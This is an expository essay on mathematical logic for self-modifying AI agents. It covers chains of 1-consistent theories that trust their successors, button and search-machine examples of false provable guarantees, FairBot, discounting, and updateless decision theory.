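The proof of Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem does not carry over to 1-consistency. Step 3 requires T₀ to be consistent with F, a Π2 claim, but a 1-consistent theory only has to be consistent with the true Π1 claims.

In fact, a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories that each prove the next 1-consistent. Pakhomov and Walsh construct one from elementary arithmetic, a weak fragment of PA, and a stronger fragment called IΣ2, which has induction for Σ2 formulas. Their nth theory is elementary arithmetic plus a sentence with two parts:

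- Some number p codes a proof in IΣ2 of a false Σ1 claim.
- Starting from elementary arithmetic, one can add 1-consistency statements p − n times, and the result is still 1-consistent.

IΣ2 is sound, so no such p exists and these theories are unsound. Their models contain a nonstandard p, and p − n falls by one from each theory to the next but never reaches 0 at a standard n. As with PA plus "PA proves a false Σ1 claim", the false axiom does not lead to false Σ1 theorems.

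We can make all the theories sound. Łełyk and Walsh give a general construction that yields such a chain when applied to 1-consistency with PA as the base. The version below puts their idea into the form of Fallenstein's chain. We call a number bad if it codes a ZFC proof of a false Σ1 claim, and let Vₙ be PA plus the axiom "if n is not bad, then Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent".

Assume that ZFC is 1-consistent, so that no ordinary number is bad. For each ordinary n, PA can prove that n is not bad, because if n codes a proof of a Σ1 claim, the claim is true and PA proves it. So every Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent. We still have to show that the theories are sound.

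1. Work in ZFC, and suppose that ZFC is not 1-consistent. Then some number n is bad, so the new axiom of Vₙ is true and Vₙ is sound. The new axiom of Vₙ₋₁ is then true too, and so on back to V₀. So V₀ is sound, and therefore 1-consistent.
2. ZFC has now proved "if V₀ is not 1-consistent, then ZFC is 1-consistent".
3. Step outside ZFC, and suppose that V₀ proves a false Σ1 claim σ. The theory ZFC + not-σ proves that V₀ is not 1-consistent, so by step 2 it proves that ZFC is 1-consistent.
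4. As in the proof that PA plus "PA proves a false Σ1 claim" is 1-consistent, ZFC + not-σ therefore proves its own consistency, and so is inconsistent. This means that ZFC proves the false claim σ, contrary to the assumption that ZFC is 1-consistent.
5. So V₀ is 1-consistent, and its Π2 theorems are true. One of them is that V₁ is 1-consistent. The same reasoning applies to V₁, and so on along the chain. All the new axioms are therefore true, and every Vₙ is sound.

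Each theory in this chain proves that the next is sound for Σ1 and Π2 claims. An agent that reasons in V₀ can therefore rely on its successor's proof that the alarm will eventually sound (Σ1), or that it will sound again however long one waits (Π2).

The construction does not extend to 2-consistency. "Bad" would then have to mean "codes a proof in ZFC of a false Σ2 claim". If n codes a proof of a true Σ2 claim, PA would have to prove that claim to prove that n is not bad, and PA does not prove every true Σ2 claim, although it does prove every true Σ1 claim.

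### Why the button argument suggests a lower limit

Fallenstein's note shows that a sound chain can carry Π1 trust, but does not claim that this is the most it can carry. The theories Vₙ have Σ1 trust and are sound. The button argument makes Π1 trust look like the most possible because, if the agents' searches have a computable limit, Later(n) is only a Σ1 claim, so Σ1 trust might seem enough to make the theories unsound.

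Suppose the button agents reason in the theories Vₙ, and agent n checks the numbers up to a limit b(n) that PA can prove to exist for every n. The argument works as far as the proof of Later(n), so every Vₙ proves that a later agent will press. Because the theories are sound, these theorems are true, and infinitely many agents press. Each agent that presses does so because the proof of Later(n) is too long for it to find.

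The proofs are long because Vₙ trusts Vₙ₊₁ only after proving that n is not bad. If n codes a proof in ZFC of "this program halts", Vₙ has to prove that the program halts, which may require running it to the end. The lengths of such runs eventually exceed any computable limit that ZFC can prove is defined for every n. If we choose a faster-growing limit, agent n also has to prove that agent n + 1's search will end, and that proof may be too long for agent n to find.

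In Herreshoff's chain, by contrast, Tₙ only has to check whether n codes a contradiction in ZF, a short calculation. We can choose a limit that covers all these calculations, so every agent finds its proof and waits, and the theories prove false Σ1 claims.

Even full trust does not always lead to false Σ1 theorems. Let Wₙ be PA plus, for each φ, the axiom "if n is not bad and Wₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ". Steps 1 to 4 of the proof for V₀ apply to W₀ with almost no change, so W₀ is 1-consistent. The later theories are also 1-consistent, because W₀ proves everything they prove. By the procrastination theorem they are all unsound, but their false theorems are Σ2 or more complex. The false button claim they prove is the one about agents that search through all proofs.

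### Lists that no program can produce

Antonio Montalbán and Vladimir Shavrukov independently asked whether Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem still holds for sequences that no program can list, such as those a program could list if it were given the answers to the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the sequence. If a program lists the theories, PA can prove which theory comes next by tracing the program's steps. For other sequences, Tₙ may not be able to prove this.

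A formula can describe a sequence of theories by picking out, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of Tₙ. Tₙ then has to prove that whatever program the formula picks out for n + 1 lists the axioms of a 2-consistent theory. Łełyk and Walsh show that no Σ2 formula can describe such a sequence, but that a Π2 formula can. They also consider a weaker requirement, where Tₙ only has to prove that a particular program lists the axioms of a 2-consistent theory, without having to prove that this is the next theory in the sequence. No Σ2 formula describes such a sequence either, provided that each theory proves that there is a next one.

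The formula can instead specify the axioms of Tₙ directly. A Π1 formula is then enough, though by Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem a Σ1 formula is not. So the answers to the halting problem are enough to produce a chain of 2-consistent theories when we describe the sequence by its axioms, but not when we describe it by programs. Similar results hold for m-consistency at every higher level m.

The existence proofs move the condition out of the axioms and into the definition of the list of theories. In the chain Vₙ, each theory has the axiom "if n is not bad, then Vₙ₊₁ is 1-consistent", and has to prove for itself that n is not bad. Łełyk and Walsh instead define their list with a formula that adds the unconditional axiom "Tₙ₊₁ is m-consistent" to Tₙ if no number up to n codes a proof of a false Σm claim in a certain stronger theory. The formula can express this condition even when Tₙ cannot prove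 that it holds. For each theory, a program can list the axioms, but no single program can produce every theory from its number. An agent needs a program to build its successor, so it can't use these chains.

In second-order arithmetic, a similar result also covers uncomputable sequences. A Π¹₁ claim has the form "every set X of numbers has a certain property", where a formula without quantifiers over sets can express the property. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true, which include all its arithmetical theorems. ACA₀ is the second-order theory that adds to basic arithmetic the sets that arithmetical formulas define, and it proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. Pakhomov and Walsh show that there is no infinite sequence, computable or not, of Π¹₁-sound, computably axiomatized theories extending ACA₀ in which each proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. Their proof follows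 the same pattern as the one for 2-consistency, except that the sentence that plays the role of D is "there is a set that codes such a sequence". This sentence doesn't need to mention a program, because a single set of numbers can code any infinite sequence of such theories.

Walsh (2021), in *An Incompleteness Theorem via Ordinal Analysis*, extended this result to theories whose axioms a program may not be able to list. The axioms only need to be definable by a formula of the form "there is a set X such that …", but the theories must extend a stronger base than ACA₀. The proof compares the theories by the lengths of the orderings that they can prove to have no infinite descent, and it does not use Gödel's second theorem.

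## Why an agent needs soundness for the claims it acts on

The button agents make their mistake because each trusts the next. An agent with no successor and no trust schema can make the same mistake if its theory proves a false Σ1 claim, as S (PA plus "PA is inconsistent") does.

### One agent and a search machine

This example is an illustration, not a case from the literature. An agent reasons in S and wants someone or something to press a button. A press is worth 100 coins to the agent, whenever it comes. The agent has two options:

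- It can press the button now, which costs 1 coin.
- It can start a machine, which costs nothing. At step n the machine checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and if so it presses the button.

The agent takes the option for which it can prove the highest payoff. S proves that pressing the button now yields 99 coins. S also proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, so it proves that the machine will press the button and that starting the machine yields 100 coins. The agent starts the machine, which never presses the button, and gets nothing.

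Waiting does not correct the mistake. As with the house alarm, S proves for each ordinary step that the machine does nothing then, so no observation refutes the agent's belief. Even if the agent can still press the button itself for 1 coin, its comparison gives the same result as before, so it keeps waiting.

An agent that reasons in PA presses the button at once, because PA does not prove that the machine will ever press it. An agent that reasons in PA + Con(PA) can prove that the machine never will.

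We can set the same trap for any theory that extends PA and proves a false Σ1 claim, by building a machine that searches for a witness to that claim. If an agent can choose among all possible machines, it is safe from such traps exactly when its theory is 1-consistent. Looking for the cheapest guarantee makes the danger worse, because a machine that never has to deliver anything can be cheaper than every machine that does, so the agent will tend to pick a false guarantee.

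### The same trap in a game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. PA proves that if "both cooperate" is provable in PA, then both programs will find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves "both cooperate".

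FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. As Levine points out, this result assumes only that PA's theorems about the outputs of the two programs are true.

If FairBot reasoned in S, an opponent could exploit it by cooperating if PA proves 0 = 1 and defecting otherwise. S proves that this opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects.

The exploit depends on an unlimited search. If both programs always stop, PA can calculate their outputs, so a theory that extends PA and proves a false claim about an output is inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough to protect a FairBot with a limited search from opponents that always stop. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses soundness to prove that one such FairBot, DupocBot, is unexploitable. It also uses soundness to show that a search for a proof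 of a false hypothesis fails, whatever length of proof the search allows.

### Which goals need which grade

A commenter on *Tiling Agents*, an Alignment Forum post, asked when an agent's proof that an action achieves a goal implies that the action really does. For theories that extend PA, the answer depends on the kind of goal and on the theory's grade between consistency and soundness. The table lists five kinds of goal and the weakest grade that guarantees that every proved claim of each kind is true. The theory U, which is PA plus "PA proves a false Σ1 claim", is 1-consistent but not 2-consistent.

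| Goal | Form | Grade that suffices | Consistent theory that can give a false guarantee | Does PA prove every true claim of this form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pipes never freeze" | Π1 | Consistent | None | No |
| "The machine presses by step 1,000,000" | Checkable outright | Consistent | None | Yes |
| "The machine eventually presses" | Σ1 | 1-consistent | S | Yes |
| "The clerk eventually answers every request" | Π2 | 1-consistent | S | No |
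| "From some point on, the machine is always silent" | Σ2 | 2-consistent | U | No |

The agent proves "if I take action b, then G", not G itself. This claim has the same form as G if a program can test whether the agent takes b.

If the clerk puts every request in a drawer and answers them all when the search machine presses its button, S proves that every request gets an answer. This guarantee is false because the machine never presses its button. A 1-consistent theory cannot prove a false guarantee of this kind, even though the goal covers infinitely many requests.

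Suppose an agent that reasons in U wants lasting silence, and consider a machine that goes through the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever a number codes a proof in PA of a Σ1 claim, the machine searches for a witness to that claim. When it finds one, it clicks and goes on to the next number. Every Σ1 theorem of PA is true, so the machine always finds a witness and clicks forever. But U proves that some number codes a proof of a false Σ1 claim, and at the first such number the machine would search forever without clicking. So U proves that the machine eventually falls silent for good, and the agent might buy it. No click ever refutes the agent's theory, since the last click could always come later.

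As the last column shows, PA proves every true "eventually" guarantee, but a stronger theory can mislead an agent by proving false ones. No consistent theory that extends PA proves a false "never" guarantee, though PA fails to prove some true ones.

### True conclusions from false lemmas

An agent's proof that something never happens, or that it happens by a fixed deadline, may rely on false lemmas and still reach a true conclusion. Suppose a house has a solar heater that runs until the mains heater comes on, and the search machine switches on the mains heater when it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. An agent that reasons in S might argue as follows. The mains heater comes on at some step d. Before d the solar heater keeps the pipes warm, and from d on the mains heater does. So the pipes never freeze. No such step exists, but the conclusion is true because the solar heater runs at every actual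 step.

Suppose instead that the solar heater is replaced with a battery that lasts for 1,000 steps, so the pipes freeze at step 1,200. If a program can calculate the temperature at each step, the calculation up to step 1,200 can be turned into a proof in PA that the pipes freeze then. S proves it too, and since S is consistent, it does not prove that the pipes never freeze. The false lemma that the mains heater will come on does not lead to that conclusion, because S also proves that the heater will not come on within 1,200 steps.

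By Kreisel's theorem, S proves no Π1 claims beyond those of PA. An agent that wants only to keep something from ever happening therefore approves the same actions in S as in PA, despite S's false axiom.

### Whether the false belief is harmless

The theories in Herreshoff's chain also prove a false Σ1 claim, that ZF is inconsistent, but each of them trusts the next completely. One could defend an agent that uses them as follows. The theories are consistent, so whatever they prove about something never happening, or about what happens by a fixed deadline, is true. The false theorem concerns a contradiction whose code is nonstandard in every model, and no clock reaches a nonstandard time. By accepting this one error, the agent can build successors for as long as it likes.

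Yudkowsky and Herreshoff answered that such an agent is wrong about its own future, because it expects its line of successors to halt. According to T₀, the line ends at the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF, where the agent reasons in plain PA and cannot approve a successor. No such number exists, and the line can continue forever.

This expectation can affect what the agent does. Suppose a bank offers it either 1 coin now or 1,000 coins when its line of successors ends. The agent can prove that the line will end, so it prefers the 1,000 coins, which never arrive because the line never ends.

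Some philosophers defend the Friedman–Sheard theory of truth on the grounds that its arithmetical theorems are all true. That defence does not apply to Herreshoff's chain, where the false theorem is arithmetical and a program's behaviour can depend on it.

The error is also less useful than the defence implies. If all the agent's goals are of the "never" kind, it can use Fallenstein's chain, which is an endless chain of sound theories. If ZFC is 1-consistent, there is another such chain in which each theory trusts the next about "eventually" and "every request". Full trust goes beyond these chains only for more complex claims, and by the procrastination theorem it then leads to some false theorems.

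### Real horizons are finite

A sceptic could object that no real sequence of agents goes on forever. Many reasonable methods give strange answers in problems with infinite time, so perhaps we should not expect this one to do better.

The agent with the search machine loses in finite time, however. It gives up 99 coins at step 0, and at every later step it still has nothing. The only infinite part of the example is the goal, which sets no deadline for the press.

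A deadline does remove the problem, as the objection says. S refutes "the machine presses by step 1,000,000", so an agent with that goal presses the button itself. The agent doesn't need to know the deadline. Let K be a symbol for the deadline, and suppose S has no axioms about K. If S could prove "the machine presses by step K", the same proof would work with any number in place of K, including 0. But PA proves that the machine does not press at step 0, so S would be inconsistent.

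Deadlines also work for a service that never ends. "The clerk eventually answers every request" is a Π2 goal, but "the clerk answers every request within 1,000 steps" is only Π1, because a program can check whether each request was answered in time. Consistency is then enough to ensure that the goal is true if the theory proves it.

A deadline only works if it is a number that the agent's theory can calculate or leaves completely open. "Before this program finishes" is not a real deadline if the program never finishes, and S can prove that such a program finishes. A deadline may also leave little room for error. In a finite tower of theories, each button agent leaves the press to the next until the last one has to do it, so if the last agent loses power, nobody presses the button.

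*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a finite horizon in its account of self-improving AI systems. Its construction requires only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded number of steps, not exact self-verification. If the successor is a program, claims about those steps can be checked, so a consistent theory that extends PA cannot prove a false one. The successor's behaviour after the horizon remains an open question.

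One can also defend the infinite case as a test of reasoning. People see at once that the only sure way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal system that puts off pressing it forever does not capture something about how they reason. This is a reason to study the problem, though it does not show that a machine with a deadline would go wrong.

### An order of successors that must end

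Another objection is that the button agents' argument would gain the base case it lacks if every successor had to come lower than its parent in an order with no infinite descent. The line of successors would then have to end, as it does in a finite tower. This remedy works if the order really has no infinite descent, but the agent's theory can be wrong about that.

The following order misleads an agent reasoning in S. Let a come below b when a is larger than b and no number smaller than a codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. PA is consistent, so in fact a comes below b whenever a is larger, and the sequence 0, 1, 2, … descends forever. But S proves that some number d is the first to code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It follows in S that no number after d comes below anything, so the descent from 0 stops at d. For each formula, S also proves that if any numbers satisfy it, one of them has none of the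 others below it.

An agent that numbers its successors 0, 1, 2 and so on can check that each comes below the one before, and can prove in S that the line will end, even though it never does. Herreshoff's chain also seems to count down, in its case to the first contradiction in ZF.

The agent needs its theory to be right that its own line of successors ends, but the theory can be wrong about other facts concerning the order. The claim that the line ends is Σ1 if a program can test whether each agent builds a successor, so a 1-consistent theory is enough. Alternatively, the designer can fix an ordinary number of generations at the start, as in a finite tower, so that the line ends whatever the agents believe.

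### Discounting

A third objection is that an agent should care about time. In ordinary decision theory, an agent often gives later payoffs less weight, so that the weights of all steps have a finite sum. Fallenstein and Soares show that this weighting turns the agent's comparison of two actions into a Π1 claim.

Let w(t) be the weight of step t. Let u(t) be the payoff at step t if the agent takes a proposed action, and f(t) the payoff if it takes its fallback action, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. The agent takes the proposed action only if it has a proof that

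w(0)u(0) + w(1)u(1) + … ≥ w(0)f(0) + w(1)f(1) + …

Both sides are infinite sums, so no program can simply add them up. But the inequality is equivalent to the statement that, for all numbers m and n,

w(0)u(0) + … + w(m)u(m) + (the total weight after step m) ≥ w(0)f(0) + … + w(n)f(n).

The left side overestimates the proposed action, because it gives the action the maximum payoff of 1 at every step after m. The right side underestimates the fallback, because it counts nothing after step n. So if the first inequality is true, the second holds for every m and n. Conversely, if the second holds for every m and n, the first is true, because the estimates approach the true totals as m and n grow.

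If a program can calculate the payoffs, the weights and their total as exact fractions, it can check the second inequality for any given m and n. The comparison is then Π1, and the theories in Fallenstein's chain trust each other about Π1 claims. An agent that uses the chain can therefore rely, through an unlimited number of rewrites, on a successor's proof that one action is at least as good as another.

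For the search machine, we can give steps 0, 1, 2 and so on the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Pressing now yields 0.99 at every step, for a total of 0.99. The machine yields 0 until it presses and 1 from then on. We can refute "the machine is at least as good" with m = 0 and n = 1. The machine does nothing at step 0, so its overestimate is 0 + 1/2 = 0.5, while the underestimate for pressing now is 0.99 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.7425. This calculation can be carried out in PA, so S, being consistent, does not prove that the machine is at least as good, and even an agent that reasons in S presses the button.

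S still proves that the machine presses at some step d and that its total value is therefore 1/2ᵈ. But for each ordinary n, S also proves that the value is less than 1/2ⁿ. So the false theorem gives the machine a positive value too small to exceed a coin's. In general, if a program can calculate the payoffs and a consistent theory extending PA proves that one option is at least as good as another, then that option really is at least as good.

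Discounting therefore answers the objection for agents that discount, but it changes the goal. With the weights above, everything after step 19 counts for less than a millionth of the total. Smaller discounts move this point later, but there is always some step after which everything counts for almost nothing. Someone who wants a manuscript to survive may care about the thousandth year as much as the tenth. The original agent did not care when the press came, so discounting cannot represent its goal.

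The method also requires payoffs that a program can compute. If the payoff at a step depends on whether a given sentence has a proof of any length, no finite check can settle even one case of the inequality, and the comparison may no longer be Π1.

### What soundness does not provide

A sound theory can be too weak to be useful. A theory with no axioms beyond logic is sound, but an agent that used it could justify almost nothing. Suppose a machine lets a stranger type in any number, runs the Goodstein sequence starting from that number, and presses the button when the sequence reaches 0. The machine always works, but PA does not prove that it works for every number. An agent that reasons in PA cannot approve the machine until it knows which number the stranger will type. An agent that reasons in ZFC can approve it without knowing the number.

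Fallenstein and Soares describe a similar weakness in Gödel machines, which Jürgen Schmidhuber designed to rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Suppose such a machine compares a new action with its fallback plan of staying as it is. The machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, a machine that stayed as it is could verify any plan, including the best one if the component that suggests plans happened to propose it. The machine therefore cannot prove that the new action is strictly better than staying as it is, even if it obviously is.

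Arithmetical soundness does not guarantee that an agent's axioms about the world are true. In Levine's example, a delivery drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone will leave the pizza in traffic even if its arithmetic is sound.

A consistent theory can prove a false "never" if it has false axioms about the world. For example, an agent whose theory has the axiom "the temperature never falls below zero" may prove that the pipes never freeze. The guarantee for Π1 claims does not apply here, because PA cannot prove facts about the weather. But a thermometer that reads −5 contradicts the axiom, and the agent can then revise its theory. No reading can contradict the axiom "the power will come back eventually", so a false "eventually" about the world is as hard to detect as the false theorem of S.

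### Agents that maximise expected utility

An agent can also act on probabilities instead of proofs. In the comments on Demski's post *seeking collaborators*, someone who appears to be Demski writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and have less suspicious-looking solutions. He also prefers proving that a whole system has some safety property to having the system prove each of its actions safe.

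Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation. This matters for tiling, as an example shows. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 1/2 × $100 − 1/2 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads refuses to pay, so before the flip it would want to modify itself into one that pays. An updateless agent pays anyway, so it has no reason to modify itself.

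Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses all its responses to possible observations at once, as a single policy. They assume that the environment is fair, meaning that the utility of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. For example, a fair environment can punish an agent for walking east but not for being written in C++. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy leads to the same behaviour without it, and by fairness the two have the same expected utility. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

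In a more demanding theorem, the agent chooses its response to each observation separately. A self-modification can change only the agent's response to one other observation. The proof compares it with a pair of ordinary choices:

1. By a finer version of the fairness assumption, modifying itself is worth as much as pretending to do so while already being disposed to give the new response.
2. This is worth no more than the best pair of responses to the two observations.
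3. The agent assumes that its own later choice will do at least as well as the later response in that best pair. Two further assumptions, about coordination between its choices and knowledge of its own decision rule, then imply that some action without self-modification is at least as good.

Demski and colleagues consider the assumption in step 3 very strong. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Their proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, which require a theory of probability that can refer to itself.

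The question about soundness remains even though Löb's theorem plays no part in this. The theorems state that an agent, judging by its own probabilities, does not want to change itself, but they do not require those probabilities to be accurate. An agent certain that the search machine would press the button could meet all the assumptions, start the machine and see no reason to modify itself.

Assigning probabilities limits the damage from a belief the agent is not certain of. If the agent gives probability q to the inconsistency of PA, starting the machine has an expected value of 100q coins, while pressing now is worth 99. The agent starts the machine only if q is above 0.99.

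An agent can be certain of something false in the same way that S can prove something false. Suppose the button agents share a probability distribution, and each presses unless it is certain that a later agent will. For every n, the distribution assigns probability 1 to "some agent after agent n presses" and probability 0 to "agent n presses". Every agent is then certain that a later one will press, so no agent presses. These values satisfy every law of probability that involves only finitely many events at a time, but they violate countable additivity, which implies that if each agent presses with probability 0, the probability that any of them does is also 0. Countable additivity has the same effect here as the omega-rule has on a theory.

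Demski and colleagues hope to extend their results with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Levine explains that a logical inductor treats these probabilities as prices, and that no fast trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit by betting against them. In the version Demski and colleagues describe, the prices at each stage need to be additive for only finitely many sentences, and this requirement alone does not rule out the button agents' distribution.

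In his essay *coherent care*, Demski discusses when it is fair to judge a decision theory by its results. He calls a decision problem calibrated for an agent if the agent's expectations match what objectively happens, and argues that there is something wrong with blaming a decision theory for a bad result when the agent's beliefs were not calibrated. Calibration is to probabilities what soundness is to proofs. The search machine problem is not calibrated for an agent that is certain the machine will press. Demski admits that calibration is not always realistic, and thinks a theory should replace it only with guarantees about what agents learn.

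An unsigned follow-up to the 2025 paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to supply such guarantees. It first shows that if the agent's estimate of its own later choice is wrong by some amount ε, self-modification can look better by at most ε. This is easy to verify, because the original proof uses the assumption of an exact estimate only once. The note then considers an agent that repeatedly makes the same kinds of choice and learns from its rewards. Under further assumptions, the average apparent advantage of self-modification tends to zero.

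That agent gets a reward in every round, which protects it much as a deadline would. If it tried the search machine for many rounds, it would get nothing each time and would learn to press the button instead. But a reward in each round can't represent a goal with no time limit. Demski and colleagues make a related point. An agent cannot learn how good a self-modification is if it changes the agent permanently, for example through an endless chain of further modifications, because the agent will not have observed all the consequences at any finite time.
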